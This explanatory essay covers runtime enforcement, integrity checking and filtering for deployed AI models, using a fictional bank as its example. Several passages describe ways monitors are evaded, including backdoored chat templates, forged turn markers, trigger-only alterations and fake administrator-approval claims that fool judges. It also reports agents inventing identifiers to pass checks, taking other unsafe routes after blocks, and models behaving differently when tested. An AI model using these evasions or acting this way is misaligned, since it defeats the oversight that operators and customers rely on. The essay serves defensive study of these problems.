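# Runtime enforcement, integrity checks and explainability for deployed AI models

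## What is there to check once a model is in use?

An AI model is in deployment once people rely on it for actual work, such as deciding on loans or answering a company's customers. Up to three parties are involved. The developer trained the model, the host runs it on its machines, and the customer sends it requests, though one company may do all three. Any of them may want to make the running model follow set rules (runtime enforcement), get proof that it is the model the host claims to run (integrity checking), or find out why it produced a given output (explainability).

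Developers also test models before release, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why that is not enough. Tests take place in controlled settings, and real users send inputs that testers did not anticipate. A model can also give different outputs when the same input is run again. Researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use. Practitioners at the institute's workshops wanted monitoring after release but had no agreed method, and one said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

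### A bank with two models

The example from here on is an imaginary bank. It runs a credit-scoring model, which takes a few dozen facts about an applicant (income, debts, missed payments) and returns a number. The bank lends if the number is high enough. It also offers an assistant, built on a language model, that answers questions about accounts and can transfer money. The bank hosts the scoring model. It could also host the assistant's model by downloading one whose weights are public, or it could be only a customer, with the model running on another company's servers.

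The scoring model does one fairly small calculation per applicant. A request to the assistant goes through more steps. Suppose a customer types that she wants to pay a 120-dollar electricity bill.

### The path of a request

The assistant starts as a file of weights, the numbers learned in training. Together with the architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation), the weights define the model. Someone could alter this file on its way from the developer to the bank. The bank could detect the change using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. If the developer signs the hash, anyone can check that their copy matches the released file.

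Often, though, people run a quantized version of that file, which stores the weights at lower precision, often about 4 bits each. They do this to save space, since seven billion weights at 16 bits each fill 14 gigabytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes a common method. A program divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale, and stores each weight as a whole-number code. Multiplying the code by the scale, and adding the block's minimum if one is stored, gives roughly the original weight. Four bits allow sixteen codes, so if a block's weights run from −0.15 to 0.15, neighbouring codes represent values 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.0437 comes back as 0.05.

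Quantizing a model produces a new file, usually made by a third party, that the developer's signature does not cover. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and compare results. The problem was more in the records than in the files. When Liu and Tsai supplied two settings missing from the model pages, they reproduced 7 of 8 files from four repositories bit for bit. The missing records still matter because a model can look harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantized, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues demonstrated in *Mind the Gap* (2025).

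The host then loads the copy into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Other things may load with it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists adapters, which are small files of extra weights that can change a model's behaviour without changing the base weights, and repositories with code that runs at loading. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) treats updates as a separate stage because they propagate automatically. The file in memory may therefore not be the one that passed an earlier check. Here the host needs attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it has loaded.

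Requests can also go to the wrong machine. In August 2025, some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers meant for much longer inputs. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that this happened to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

When the customer's sentence arrives, the bank's software puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains standing instructions such as to deal only with this customer's accounts. A chat template, which is a small program, then merges the instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, with markers where each speaker's turn begins. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models have no built-in way to tell who is speaking and depend on these markers. In GGUF, the usual file format for quantized models, the template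 is stored in the same file as the weights, and a tampered template can add hidden instructions without changing the weights. A filter (a classifier of text) that inspects the customer's message will miss these instructions, but checking a hash that covers the template will detect the tampering.

Outsiders can forge the markers too. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 tokenizers, the programs that turn text into numbers for a model, and found that ordinary text in a prompt could pass for a marker in every one. This is a problem for a bank whose assistant processes payment references written by strangers.

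The tokenizer cuts the merged text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. At every layer, the model computes a long list of values, called activations, for each token. It uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The host's software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A host with access to the activations can attach a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input, to look for signs of misuse that don't show in the wording.

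Errors can also occur when a deployed model selects its next token. Anthropic's chips did some steps in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so different parts of the calculation ranked different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration. In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers fixed this and removed an old workaround, which exposed a second bug that returned completely wrong candidate tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Neither bug would have changed a hash of the weights. Anthropic investigated because users complained; its own evaluations had not captured the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

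The model's finished answer may be text for the customer, which a filter can inspect before it goes out. It may also be a tool call, a structured request for another program to act, such as by moving 120 dollars between accounts. Before the transfer runs, a policy engine, a program outside the model that allows or refuses each action by written rules, can check that the payee is on the customer's list and the sum is below her daily limit. However, blocking a bad transfer doesn't ensure that the bill gets paid. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports one study of agents (models that act through tools) in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The paper cautions that the finding needs independent replication.

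### Thresholds and error rates

Filters and probes typically return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the check acts. At any threshold, the check can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the miss rate *m* is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Raising the threshold lowers *f* and raises *m*.

Small rates can still mean a lot of trouble when harm is rare. Say the bank's assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, 50 of them attempts at fraud, and its filter has *f* = 1% and *m* = 10%. The filter catches 45 of the attempts and flags about 1,000 honest customers. If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of flags that are right is

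*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*],

which here comes to about 4%. A higher threshold might bring *f* down to 0.1% and *m* up to 40%. Then the bank troubles only 100 honest customers, and 20 frauds get past the filter instead of 5. Mathematics does not settle which is better; that depends on what a fraud costs and what a blocked customer costs.

A loan cut-off is also a threshold, but the bank acts on scores below it rather than above it. The bank finds out which of its borrowers default, but it rarely learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore cannot measure either error rate directly, because the totals of good payers and defaulters both include people it refused. It can count only the share of its actual borrowers who default, and has to estimate the rest.

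### Why one check cannot stand in for another

Inspecting a model's answers can miss changes to its deployment that a direct check of the components detects. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, using synthetic tasks and mostly small open models. They treated a deployment as six components: the model with its tokenizer, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieved documents, the supporting software and the program that edits the text afterwards. They altered one component at a time and had judges of increasing strength score the outputs. Simple rules accepted 88.6% of the outputs from altered deployments and GPT-5-nano, a language model acting as judge, accepted 94.1%, while a comparison of the components' hashes accepted none.

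The comparison is a little unfair to the judge, whose task was to assess whether the answers were good, and most were. In one pairing the substitute model outscored the declared one, 100% against 92.8%, so a harmless answer can come from the wrong model. In a more telling test, Su and colleagues had GPT-5-nano look for signs of tampering. It flagged 54.0% of outputs from the untouched deployment and 52.6% of those from the deployment with an altered system prompt, which is no better than chance. Moving the threshold did not help because the scores for the two deployments overlapped everywhere.

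Su and colleagues also prove a limit for any test that uses outputs alone. Let ε be the average distance between the two deployments' output probabilities on the test inputs (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap), and let *N* be the number of outputs tested. Then

(1 − *m*) − *f* ≤ *N*ε.

The left side is how much more often the test flags the altered deployment than the original. If an alteration takes effect only when a trigger word appears, and no test input contains that word, ε is zero, so the right side is zero for any *N*. In the experiment, one such alteration changed no decisions on the ordinary test but produced harmful outputs on 81% of requests containing the trigger.

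Hash checks can also miss changes that affect a model's outputs. When Su and colleagues changed the temperature, a setting for how randomly the software picks tokens, a third of the outputs changed but every hash still matched, because temperature was not on their list of components. The check can fail over a harmless change too, as it did when they reworded the system prompt without affecting any decisions. A match shows that the listed components are unchanged, but not that they work well. The bank could run a correctly signed model that discloses one customer's balance to another.

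Explanations don't block anything by themselves. If the assistant sends 12,000 dollars instead of 120, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that many models write before an answer) may help the bank find out why, but it doesn't stop the transfer. The text must also be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. The bank could have a second program inspect the reasoning beforehand and halt suspicious transfers, but that program would be a runtime check with its own *f* and *m*. An explanation also doesn't show that the right model is running. Feature attribution, which divides a credit score among the applicant's data, works just as well on the wrong scoring model as on the right one.

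### The same model with different inputs

A bank may notice in spring that its scoring model is rejecting far more applicants than it did in autumn. Someone may have replaced the model, or the applicants' data may have changed.

In early 2025, many student loan borrowers in the United States saw their credit scores fall sharply, although the scoring model, Equifax Risk Score 3.0, had not changed. The government had paused payments on federal student loans in 2020, and for a year after they resumed, missed payments stayed off borrowers' credit reports. That grace period ended in October 2024. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reports that more than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers then lost over 100 points. Delinquent borrowers who had scored between 620 and 719 lost 140 points on average, enough to take even a 719 below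 620, where new credit becomes unlikely.

A hash of the scoring model would have matched before and after the shift. To detect the shift, a lender has to compare incoming data over time, such as the share of applicants with a recent missed payment. The model may not have become less accurate. An earlier post from the New York Fed describes how pandemic relief had improved the scores of delinquent borrowers, so the older scores may have been the misleading ones. A lender that set its cut-off during the pause would want to test it again either way.

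With language models, the line between model and input is harder to draw. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to changes around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug discarded earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers, which caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The layer that runs the model was unaffected, so a check on the weights would not have detected the problem. The model processes a system prompt as input, but customers experience it as part of the product, so an integrity check meant for them has to cover it.

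InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff missed the problems partly because they used different builds from the public. An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, examined the records of 6,852 sessions, including the reasoning text and 234,760 tool calls, and found that the assistant had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the two largely agree on the symptoms. People usually collect such records to explain single answers, but here they provided evidence of a change in the whole system.

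### Who asks for which check

Developers do not want altered copies of their models circulating under their name, and they want limits on misuse to hold on machines they do not control. A host is responsible for what its assistant does, so it also needs enforcement. It may also need to prove to customers that it is serving them honestly, because they cannot inspect the model and see little except the text it returns. Rao and colleagues count this lack of direct visibility into models among the main gaps in monitoring. A customer who pays for a large model has good reason to want to know whether the host has substituted a smaller one.

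Regulators want evidence that a bank understands and supervises its models, but US guidance treats the imaginary bank's two models differently. *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued with two other banking agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers the scoring model. The guidance expressly excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it does not cover the assistant, which is the model that can move money. It sets no enforceable standards even for scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains the same text and replaces a 2011 letter.

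When a bank refuses an applicant, she wants to know what counted against her and whether it was true. A hash of the model is of little help with that. If a loan company has wrongly reported that she missed a payment, the right model may still turn her down while following all its rules.

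## Which rules can a runtime check guarantee?

Suppose the bank gives its assistant three rules. It must never transfer more than 1,000 dollars a day to the same payee, it must never email a customer's personal data to a stranger, and a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A policy engine can guarantee the transfer limit, but even one that never makes a mistake cannot guarantee the confirmations. The rule about personal data depends on a judgement that any check will sometimes get wrong.

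### Watching and stopping

The difficulty with confirmations predates language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the file access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

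Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so irreversibly after a finite number of steps. The transfer limit is a safety property because once 1,001 dollars have gone to one payee in a day, nothing the assistant does later can undo the violation.

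A monitor observes one run at a time, so it can only enforce rules about single runs. The program might end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will repair it. The monitor must also make any rejection after finitely many steps, so the violation must be detectable by then.

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and then stops the program if it tries to send a message.

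A rule that no customer is locked out of her account forever is not a safety property, because any lockout that has lasted a finite time might still end. The rule becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum lockout time, such as a day. However, not every safety property is enforceable. A monitor can detect that a lockout has reached the one-day limit, but it can't prevent this by stopping the program, because time keeps passing.

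Some rules are about how a program's possible runs compare with each other. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends partly on what it would have output if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but it will also stop some harmless runs. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks every action enforces every safety property that permits doing nothing.

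### Holding an action back

Five years later, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton. It can suppress an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and insert the action later.

Ligatti and colleagues required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the effect of a run that already obeys the rule. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocks everything would count as a success.

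An edit automaton can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, such as the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This rule isn't a safety property because after any unconfirmed payment the confirmation may still arrive. The automaton holds each payment back until a confirmation comes and then releases both together, so a payment that is never confirmed never goes out.

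This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a rule exactly when it passes through infinitely many points at which the run so far obeys the rule. At each of these points, the automaton releases the actions it has held back.

Here, that requires one confirmation to settle all the payments before it. If each payment needs its own confirmation, the order might be pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay C, confirm B, and so on without end. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but one is always outstanding, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can release them. Ligatti and colleagues show the same problem with programs that open and close several files.

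They also point out that a monitor cannot fake an action that needs a response from the outside world. If it only pretends to send an email, no reply will come. Similarly, if the bank's confirmation is a receipt from the electricity company, the receipt won't come while the monitor holds back the payment.

### Gates before irreversible actions

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a single-author preprint, sets out a theory of enforcement for agents whose actions cannot be undone. A gate receives each proposed action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another.

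Ray uses payments and confirmations to show what an edit automaton can do that a gate can't. Suppose the assistant's first proposal is a payment. If a confirmation will follow, the run satisfies the rule, so a transparent gate has to let the payment through. If no confirmation will follow, a sound gate has to block it. The gate must decide before anyone knows whether a confirmation will follow, and it has the same information in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Replacing the payment doesn't help. A different action would alter a run that satisfies the rule, and an equivalent payment would still break the rule if no confirmation followed.

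The bank could change the rule and require the customer to confirm before the assistant pays. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and the gate only has to record what she has confirmed. But this change doesn't help with receipts, which exist only after the payment.

Ray's main theorem is that a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule permits at least one run, the rule is a safety property, and the gate's memory is enough to tell acceptable beginnings of a run from unacceptable ones. In Ray's model, the memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values (such as the logged-in customer's name) and a counter for each key, such as each payee.

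The gate can easily enforce the transfer limit of 1,000 dollars per payee per day by keeping a running total for each payee and date. When the assistant proposes a transfer, the gate adds the amount to the relevant total. If the result exceeds 1,000 dollars, the gate blocks the transfer. Otherwise, it allows the transfer and stores the new total. For example, after a transfer of 900 dollars, it would block another of 120 dollars to the same payee on the same day. The gate needs a trusted clock to supply the date, because an assistant that could choose the date could evade the limit by switching to a date with no earlier transfers.

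The theorem assumes that every fact the gate consults is correct, and it covers only the rule as written. A limit of 1,000 dollars per payee doesn't stop the assistant from splitting 12,000 dollars evenly among twelve payees. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four small rule-checking programs on an agent that handles airline bookings. One was right all 161 times it blocked something, but only 5% of another's blocks were correct. Having a language model write the rules is also risky. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the meaning.

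### Checking the rules themselves

A bank with many rules will want to test them before relying on them. A basic test checks whether each rule can ever fire, because a rule written incorrectly may never block anything.

Ray proves that for some rule languages no program can perform this test on every rule. This holds for any language with two counters that can go up, go down and trigger something at zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so someone can write a rule that fires exactly when the imitated program halts. A tool that could always tell whether such a rule ever fires would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The gate could still enforce the rule, because it only has to follow the counters one step at a time.

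The test becomes possible if counters only go up, the rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers, and each payee has separate counters. For a limit of 1,000 dollars, the tool can treat all totals above 1,000 as equivalent, which leaves finitely many cases to consider. The payees are interchangeable, so if a rule can fire, it can fire in a run that involves a single payee. The memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the running time may grow much faster. This restricted language can still express spending limits, quotas, logging in before access, and a ban on sending anything after the customer withdraws permission. It can also express daily limits, because each date gets its own counter and no counter has to be reset at midnight.

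*Tether* (2026) shows how large a realistic rule set can be. Its benchmark policy has 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exemptions. A user can state a property the policy should have, and a language model then tries to prove it in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The model may also propose a sequence of actions that would violate the property. Lean rejects wrong proofs, but if the model fails to find a proof, the property may still hold or may not.

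### When the check has to guess

A counter can't be used to detect whether an email contains personal data, so the gate needs a judge, typically a language model that scores each proposed action for risk. As with the fraud filter, lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted actions.

This trade-off has a limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any permitted miss rate, one kind of test has the fewest false alarms. It divides the probability of the evidence if the action were a violation by its probability if the action were harmless, and blocks the actions with the highest ratios. The lowest false-alarm rate for each miss rate forms a curve called the frontier. Ray applies this to gates and concludes that, as long as the gate's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes, no threshold, combination of judges or other rule that uses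 the same information can get below the frontier.

More information can help a judge make fewer errors, but only if the judge can use it. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Each call appeared twice with identical wording, once prompted by the user and once by untrusted tool output, which made it unauthorized. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights scored 56% at picking out the unauthorized version (ties counted as half), and one with 7 billion scored 97%.

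Even a good judge can fail over a long task. If it misses a share *m* of violations, and the agent attempts *H* violations one after another, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*H*.

If the judge misses 2% of violations (*m* = 2%) and all 20 steps are violations (*H* = 20), it catches every one with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. So at least one gets through about 33% of the time. If only a share *b* of the steps are violations, *bm* replaces *m*. With *b* = 5%, the risk over 20 steps falls to about 2%.

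The formula assumes that the misses are independent. If one disguise fools the judge either every time or never, the chance of at least one miss in twenty attempts stays near 2%. However the misses are related, the risk can't exceed *H* times *m*, which is 40% here. To keep the risk below 5% without assuming independence, a bank would need a miss rate of 0.25% per step.

### A guarantee from past violations

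A bank can set its threshold using conformal risk control, whose guarantee requires no assumption about how the judge's scores are distributed. Suppose the bank has 99 examples of past violations and wants to miss at most 5% of new ones. The judge scores all 99, and the bank sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and blocks everything at or above it. If new violations resemble the old ones, the next violation is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is 5%.

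For *n* examples and a target miss rate *t*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)*t* rounded down. *CORA* (2026), which uses the method for an agent that operates a phone, derives the bound slightly differently. It sums the losses on the *n* examples, adds 1 as the worst possible loss on the new case, and requires the total divided by *n* + 1 to be at most the target.

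*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the certificate's 5% is an average over all the sets of examples the bank might have collected, so the threshold from one unlucky set can miss more than 5%. The certificate also does not limit false blocks. If (*n* + 1)*t* is less than 1, there is no *k*-th lowest score, and the only way to meet the target is to block everything. This happens with fewer than 19 examples for a target of 5%, and with fewer than 399 for 0.25%, the target needed for twenty steps. Ray shows that calibrating on whole tasks instead of single steps avoids dividing the target by twenty, but the bank then needs a collection of comparable whole tasks.

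Ray ran into this problem when testing 23 judges on AgentDojo, which supplied 97 harmless instructions and 35 harmful ones. Ray used half of the examples to set the threshold and half to test it. Half of 35 is fewer than the 19 violations needed for a 5% target, so all 23 gates blocked everything. At a 10% target, the threshold was the lowest score of any violation in the half used to set it. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as judge, the gate then missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless instructions. More examples would allow a less cautious threshold, but a bank may not have many recorded violations of a new rule.

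The assumption that new violations resemble old ones (exchangeability) is hard to defend when fraudsters change their methods. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the method to agents' tool calls. With a fixed threshold, violations increased as the calls differed more from the calibration data, and the certificate did not extend to a set of tools absent from calibration. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a threshold meant to keep the error rate on school mathematics problems to 5% failed in all ten runs when the problems came in a different order, and the error rate reached 14.6%.

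An attacker can also attack the judge directly. Ray added a 16-token claim of prior administrator approval to the text of the 35 harmful instructions. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Gemma 2 9B went from missing 23% of the violations to missing 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed fewer violations with the added text.

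If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η per step, the certified risk over a task of *H* steps rises from δ to δ + *H*η. Over twenty steps, an η of one percentage point raises the risk from 5% to 25%. The bank could compensate by aiming for a lower miss rate, but it would need proof that no attack can raise the rate by more than η per step. Testing attacks only shows that η is at least as large as the largest increase found. The transfer limit doesn't have this weakness, because a claim that an administrator has approved the payment doesn't affect its counters.

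### What the agent does after a block

So far the judge has assessed a fixed set of actions. In deployment, a blocked agent may give up, ask the customer or try something else, so the gate's decisions affect which actions it has to assess next.

Ray measured this by running a Qwen agent on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace tasks, with attacks planted in the material it read. The model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates.

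| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-weight judge, threshold 0.7 | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-weight judge, threshold 0.5 | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most of the attacks, but it also reduced task completion. In the workspace tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the banking tasks, it blocked 91% of calls, but completion only fell from 38.2% to 37.5%. The share of calls blocked is therefore a poor predictor of the drop in task completion. With the lighter gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 30, but this drop was not statistically significant across the task groups.

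Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the three groups in which attacks had succeeded, and compared each episode with and without a gate. For the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of these successes may be due to chance, because the agent without a gate fell for 45 attacks in the original run and 38 in the rerun with the same set-up.

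The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these counts. Its example is two assistants that each take up to two steps. Each assistant's first proposal is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is harmless for both assistants. If the gate blocks it, assistant A's second proposal is still harmless, but assistant B's is a violation half the time. The records and judge's scores from running the two assistants without a gate look exactly alike.

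To rule out violations completely, a gate has to block the first proposal from either assistant. It can then allow A's second proposal, so it blocks an average of half a harmless action per task. With B, it has to block the second proposal too, which raises that average to one. The bank can't discover this difference through any analysis of the ungated records, so it has to run the assistant with the gate in place.

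A gate can also block fewer harmless proposals at the same level of risk if it stores the scores of proposals it has blocked. In another of Ray's calculated examples, a retry is a violation 60% of the time after a high-scoring proposal and 2% after a low-scoring one, though the retries themselves get identical scores. With the risk held to 5%, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task, compared with 1.14 for a gate with a single fixed threshold.

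Experiments with other agents have given mixed results on whether blocking helps them finish a task properly. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left few tasks both safe and correct. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on customer-service tasks and had each model check its own proposed actions. After a block, the agents completed at most 21% of the tasks, and almost none of the complex retail ones. In many of the tasks completed unsafely, the agent invented a customer's identifier to get past a compulsory identity check. The agent and its checks together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an agent without checks. After three rejections in a row, the software accepted the last proposal anyway, so some of the unsafe actions got through by design.

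Reddy and colleagues found the opposite effect with their rule-checking programs, which look up the booking in the database and give the agent a reason when they block something. With the programs, GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0% of airline tasks correctly, up from 29.6%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they didn't repeat that test. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade, so a forbidden change left the final booking wrong. Blocking the change prevented that and gave the agent another chance. The programs added little in a retail test where the tools already rejected forbidden changes.

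## How do filters on requests and answers work, and what do they cost?

Developers train filters to judge whether an answer would help someone make a chemical weapon. Anthropic has described two generations of such filters in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the first, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that uses less compute. Both generations are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

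### From a written policy to a trained filter

Training starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and restricted categories. In one example from Sharma and colleagues, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is there to stop the filter from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

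A language model then writes examples for every category. Anthropic used a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, since an ordinary model would decline to write the harmful examples. This model wrote requests and then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another language model removed any refusals.

Other programs made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and by varying the system prompt. They also added jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic mixed in harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false positives. Its engineers then fine-tuned an existing language model, training it further on all of this for the one task.

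Sharma and colleagues compared trained filters, made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the simpler method of giving a larger general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rules in a prompt and asking for a verdict. The trained filters stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. However, changing their rules requires new examples and another round of training.

### Choosing the threshold

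The bank in the previous section set the miss rate it would tolerate and accepted the resulting false-positive rate. Anthropic instead set limits on false positives. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for a filter on requests and one for a filter on answers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

Two of the limits used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The filters could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on conversations with several turns, and had to keep it at or below 5% on single questions. The third limit allowed an increase of up to 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

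As with the bank's threshold, these limits may not hold for customers who write differently from the people in WildChat.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually show an answer as they generate it, so a filter that checked only the finished answer would act after the user had seen it. Anthropic's answer filter produces a new score after every token, estimating the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given the text so far.

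Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *p*ₜ be the filter's score after *t* tokens. For each training example, the filter's loss is

λ*L* − Σₜ [*y* log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)].

The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. It is large when the filter gives low scores to a harmful answer or high scores to a harmless one. *L* is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. This loss keeps the filter from drifting too far from the language model it started as.

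In use, the software stops the answer as soon as one token's score passes the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the first three tokens score 0.02, 0.10 and 0.64, the answer ends at the third token, even if the fourth would have scored 0.2. Only the highest score so far matters, so a long answer has more chances of a false alarm than a short one.

The training reflects this by gradually replacing *p*ₜ in the formula with

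(1 − ω)*p*ₜ + ω max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects how the filter changes.

The filter also depends on the software that carries out its decisions. During testing, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer, so one participant seemed to have defeated the whole system.

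### What the 2025 filters achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red-teaming, or inviting people to attack it to find its weaknesses. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

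This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, though, which was too much for it to be deployed. The better-known figures are for a later version with narrower rules that covered only chemical weapons. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of Anthropic's traffic than the model alone, and it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own training.

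So the long human test and the low refusal rate come from different systems. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider subject matter, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38% is also a rough estimate, because it represents 19 of 5,000 conversations.

### Reading the answer together with the request

The 2025 system used two filters. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, so it has to predict what the answer is likely to contain. An output filter checks the answer without seeing the request, so it can lack the context it needs to tell whether the answer is harmful. For example, "yes, the second one will work" could refer to a poison or a type of paint.

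Because of weaknesses in this design, Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with an exchange filter. It first scores the request alone, then scores the request and answer together as the answer appears. Anthropic's existing input filter could do this without special training.

Cunningham and colleagues compared designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters (0.01871 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange filter (0.00885 per thousand).

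Two is a very small number to base a rate on. If both designs were equally vulnerable, the exchange filter would do this well by luck about a quarter of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this makes little difference. A definite drawback of the exchange filter was that it used 50% more computing than the pair, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

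### Cascades

Most exchanges are plainly harmless, so running a compute-heavy filter on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a lightweight filter checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the heavier filter. The first filter can raise many false alarms because its flags only trigger a second check, which the user never notices.

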